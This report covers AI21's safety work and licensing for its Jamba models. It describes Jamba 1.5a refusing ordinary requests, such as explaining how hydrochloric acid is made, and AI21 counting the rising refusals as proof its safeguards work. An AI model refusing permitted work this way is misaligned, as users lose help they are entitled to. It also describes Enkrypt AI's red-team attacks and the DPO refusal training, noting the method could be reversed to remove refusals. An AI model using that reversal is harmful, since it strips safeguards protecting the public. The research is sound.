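AI21 appears to have done no further safety work on v0.1. It did safety work on later Jamba models instead, and repeatedly changed the terms under which it offered them.

### Jamba-Instruct, the hosted version

In spring 2024 AI21 opened a public preview of Jamba-Instruct, "the aligned version of Jamba". AI21 wrote in the announcement that it had added further training, chat abilities and safety guardrails to make the model suitable for "immediate and secure enterprise use". Customers used the model through AI21's own platform, and AI21 did not offer downloadable weights in the announcement.

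In the announcement, AI21 also made its plainest statement about the open model, writing that Jamba "requires extensive independent fine-tuning to ensure output that's safe, accurate, and relevant", whereas with Jamba-Instruct "we've already done the heavy lifting". Lieber and colleagues had asked only for "additional adaptation". A short training run like the 168 steps behind Jambatypus would hardly count as extensive fine-tuning.

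For the next few months, people could choose between a free model without safeguards and a hosted one with them. The split made some sense, because researchers still had the base version and AI21 could enforce its usage guidelines and fix faults in the model on its own servers. But the safety work missing from the free model was now part of what AI21 was selling, so the company had little reason to make the free model safer. Users who could not send data to an outside server, such as a hospital with patient records, could run v0.1 privately but would have had to do the alignment themselves.

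It is unclear how much safer Jamba-Instruct was. AI21 advertised the model's quality, price and results on long documents, but the announcement contains no safety results and no description of the guardrails.

### Jamba 1.5 and its licence

In August 2024 AI21 released the weights of two instruction-tuned models. Jamba 1.5 Mini is the same size as v0.1, and Jamba 1.5 Large has 398 billion parameters, 94 billion of them active. Anyone could now download a tuned Jamba, but on narrower terms. Users had to log in to Hugging Face, share their contact details and accept AI21's own licence, the *Jamba Open Model License Agreement* (2024).

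| Point | Apache 2.0 (v0.1) | Jamba Open Model License (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | None | Must follow the law and AI21's acceptable use policy |
| Large companies | Same rights as anyone | No commercial use above $50 million in annual revenue |
| Government bodies | Same rights as anyone | No licence unless AI21 agrees to grant one |
| Withdrawal | Irrevocable, except for patent rights | AI21 may end it for any breach, and the user must erase all copies |
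| Passing the model on | Include the licence and keep the notices | Bind the recipient to the same agreement |

The revenue limit counts all of a company's income and that of its affiliates, whether or not any of it came from Jamba. A company above the limit may not use the model even for internal operations, and its licence ends automatically if it does. Anyone who publishes a model built with Jamba must start its name with "Jamba". Users must cover AI21's losses if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model. If a court does not let AI21 exclude its liability entirely, the agreement caps it at five dollars.

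The license's acceptable use policy and the requirement to pass it on are the parts that help with safety. The v0.1 warning didn't restrict use or have to be passed on, and the first fine-tunes omitted it. Most of the license's other terms protect AI21's sales. The revenue limit excludes larger companies, which are more likely to employ lawyers and safety staff than the small developers it allows.

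The government clause may even have hindered outside testing. Read literally, it covers a state-run AI safety institute and perhaps some public universities, so these would have needed AI21's permission to examine the model. The agreement itself does not require anyone to add guardrails or preserve the tuned model's refusals, so any such duty would have to come from the separate use policy.

AI21 kept this licence for its next release, as AI21 Labs' *AI21 Jamba Mini 1.6* shows.

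### What AI21 disclosed about safety in Jamba 1.5

The Jamba Team's paper on the two models, *Jamba-1.5* (2024), has a section on alignment and safety, which the v0.1 paper lacked. The team writes that the models "default to a business code of conduct". AI21 had drawn up 60 tenets, each describing behaviour its models should avoid, and grouped them under four of the five AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Those four cover wellbeing, fairness, transparency and security. AI21 treated the fifth, accountability, as the company's own responsibility. It also promised to publish the full list of tenets.

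It is unclear how the tenets affected the models. The team writes that they "can be used" for training and testing but doesn't say that anyone had used them. Its description of the training covers supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. It gives four kinds of example, none of which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests: questions about tables, questions about documents, calls to outside software, and drafting tasks with set constraints.

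AI21 Labs described a fuller process in its April 2025 white paper on Jamba 1.5a. It wrote that training included several rounds of reinforcement, in which human reviewers looked at answers that broke the code of conduct and their feedback made such answers less likely. The Jamba Team may have left this out of its paper, or AI21 may have introduced it afterwards. AI21 didn't specify in the white paper which models went through this process.

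The paper reports two safety tests. RealToxicity gives a model the opening words of sentences from the web and measures how toxic its continuations are, with lower scores being better. Jamba 1.5 Mini scored 8.1 and Large 6.7, compared with 8.2 for Google's Gemma-2 9B. AI21 published no such score for v0.1, so these figures don't show how much the tuning helped. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, Mini scored 54.1 and Large 58.3, compared with 46.4 for v0.1.

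Neither test measures whether a model will help someone who asks for something dangerous. AI21 Labs' model card for Jamba 1.5 repeats both sets of scores but has no warning like the v0.1 notice.

### Jamba 1.5a and the work with Enkrypt AI

The missing test came from Enkrypt AI, which attacked Jamba 1.5 Mini with prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, a practice called red teaming. The model produced harmful output in about 62% of the tests for it. That was slightly worse than Mistral's small model, at 61%, and it is a poor result for a model that AI21 had tuned for business. (In the white paper AI21 calls 1.5 Mini the "base model", meaning only the starting point for the new work. The figures do not describe v0.1.)

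Enkrypt AI then used its findings to generate synthetic training data. Each item has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In one item, the prompt presents a request for divisive propaganda as a study. The rejected answer begins "Sure, here is an analysis", and the preferred one is a stock refusal. The data included 690 prompts aimed at Jamba's particular weaknesses and more than 50,000 from Enkrypt AI's general collection.

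The training method was a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). The standard version adjusts the model's weights to reduce this quantity for each item:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] )

Here p(good) and p(bad) are the probabilities that the model in training assigns to the preferred and rejected answers, and p₀ stands for the same probabilities in the model before training. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Developers like the method because it learns from the pairs without a second model to score answers. AI21 doesn't explain how its variant differed.

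Enkrypt AI repeated the cycle, attacking the retrained model and generating new data about whatever still worked. A case study by Enkrypt AI puts the number of rounds at four. The white paper gives these results, in which lower is better:

| Test | Jamba 1.5 Mini | Jamba 1.5a | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 61.67 | 14.44 | 39.44 | 12.78 |
| Bias | 87.86 | 81.65 | 86.3 | 87.08 |
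| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics | 14 | 10.33 | 8 | 7.33 |
| Toxicity | 13.64 | 2.73 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Insecure code | 78.67 | 49.78 | 24.44 | 46.67 |

Harmful output and toxicity fell sharply, but bias barely changed, and the improvement on weapons-related topics, where a failure could matter most, was modest. AI21 also reported that the model rose from 80th to 11th place on Enkrypt AI's safety leaderboard, ahead of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. But Claude 3 Haiku did better than it on four of these five tests and GPT-4o-mini on three, so the ranking must depend heavily on how Enkrypt AI combines its scores.

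AI21 wanted to show that the extra safety training barely reduced Jamba 1.5 Mini's ability. On Arena Hard, in which another language model judges answers to 500 difficult user requests, the score fell from 43.4 to 42.9. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, it rose from 44.67 to 44.86. The Jamba Team had earlier reported an Arena Hard score of 46.1 for the original 1.5 Mini, so two measurements of the same model differed by 2.7 points, more than the 0.5-point drop after safety training.

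The model wholly or partly refused 10.2% of Arena Hard requests, up from 3%, an increase from about 15 requests to 51. AI21 attributes the lower score to these refusals and presents them as evidence that the safeguards work. Some of its examples are unconvincing. Jamba 1.5a refused to explain how to make hydrochloric acid, which is ordinary chemistry, and to write a debater's speech accusing the US Republican Party of hypocrisy. A business user would notice refusals like these more than a half-point change in a benchmark score.

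Both companies had a commercial interest in a good result. AI21 was selling Jamba to businesses, and Enkrypt AI presents the project to potential customers as a success. Enkrypt AI also found the weaknesses, generated the training data and ran all the safety tests. AI21 does not explain how the test prompts and training prompts were kept apart. If they were similar, the model could have improved more on the tests than against new attacks. The drop in harmful output is large enough that it is probably real, but it needs an outside check. The companies made such a check easier by putting the aligned model and the Jamba-specific data on Hugging Face.

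The project is also relevant to AI21's advice to v0.1's users because it shows that an outside company could make Jamba's public weights considerably safer. But that company was a specialist that already had tens of thousands of examples and worked with AI21's support. Someone could also use the same method to train a model to stop refusing, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers.

### Jamba2 and the return to Apache 2.0

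AI21 went back to Apache 2.0 in October 2025 with a small model, as SiliconANGLE's *A121 Labs’ Jamba Reasoning 3B is a powerful tiny model* (2025) reported. In January 2026 it released Jamba2 under the same licence, in a 3-billion-parameter version and a Mini version with the same 52 billion parameters as v0.1. The return to Apache 2.0 removed the revenue limit, the government clause and the binding use policy for these models.

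Jamba2 Mini's training was much more elaborate than that of earlier Jamba models. According to the *AI21 Jamba2 Mini* model card, AI21 started from Jamba 1.5's original training and added 500 billion tokens of selected text. It then used supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and several phases of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. AI21 used DPO in Jamba 1.5a to teach refusals, but it doesn't state what preferences it taught Jamba2.

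The model card contains no safety tests, no warning and no section on limitations. AI21 tested how well the model follows instructions and sticks to the documents it receives, and had people compare its answers to 100 business prompts with a Mistral model's. This kind of accuracy matters to companies but has little to do with misuse.

This is an odd reversal from the v0.1 card, where AI21 told users that the model had no moderation and that they should add guardrails. AI21 describes Jamba2 as "production-optimized", and the sample code sets it up as an assistant that answers employees' questions about company policy. A tuned model needs less of a warning, and it would be wrong to call Jamba2 unaligned. But developers cannot tell from the card whether it refuses any requests. AI21 Labs' *AI21 Jamba2 3B*, which covers a model that runs on phones, omits this too.

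As with v0.1, AI21 Labs' franker warnings are not on the page where developers get the model. In its online documentation for the Jamba family, AI21 warns that the models can contradict themselves and perpetuate racial, religious and gender stereotypes. It also says that anyone using Jamba must comply with its terms of service and usage guidelines. That is true of customers on its platform, but the Apache 2.0 license does not impose this condition on people who download Jamba2.

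The same documentation shows that the v0.1 card was out of date. AI21 lists 6 May 2025 as the date it deprecated Jamba 1.5 Mini on its own service, but a year later the card still directed readers to that model. Newcomers who followed the card's advice got a tuned model, but one that had failed most of Enkrypt AI's tests for harmful output, even though Jamba 1.5a and Jamba2 were both available.

### Outside assessments of AI21's openness

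The European Open Source AI Index checks which parts of a model its developer has released. As of April 2026, its entry for Jamba2 Mini lists the weights and licence as open. The index found no training data, training code or datasheet describing the data, and it found a blog post but no scientific paper. It judged the model card partly informative. Jamba2 therefore has less technical documentation than v0.1, which came with a detailed paper.

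Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose, gave AI21 25 in 2023, 75 in 2024 and 66 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) put the average at about 41, and only IBM and the business software company Writer scored higher than AI21. The questions changed in 2025, so the nine-point fall may not mean that AI21 became more secretive overall. However, it no longer disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its training, as it had in 2024.

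The high scores call for caution because AI21 submitted its own report, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that do so score considerably higher. The Jamba Team also cited AI21's second place in May 2024 as a sign of accountability, but that score was for the older Jurassic-2, not a Jamba model. The 2025 score is for Jamba 1.6. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, the company states that its training data includes licensed data, model-generated text, and data from its own products used with users' permission. AI21 had disclosed none of this for v0.1.

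The two indexes, neither of which measures how safe a model is, conflict less than they seem to, because Stanford's gives credit for answering questions about the data, while the European score is based on whether the data itself is available.

AI21's staff cuts in May 2026, which Ynetnews' *Amnon Shashua’s AI firm cuts over 60% of staff* also reported, left fewer people to maintain the models and their cards. The company also stopped selling standalone models, so it had less commercial reason to maintain them. Two months later, Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* reported that Shashua planned to leave the company and its board. Shoham and Goshen would then be the only founders left to decide whether the models and cards are updated.
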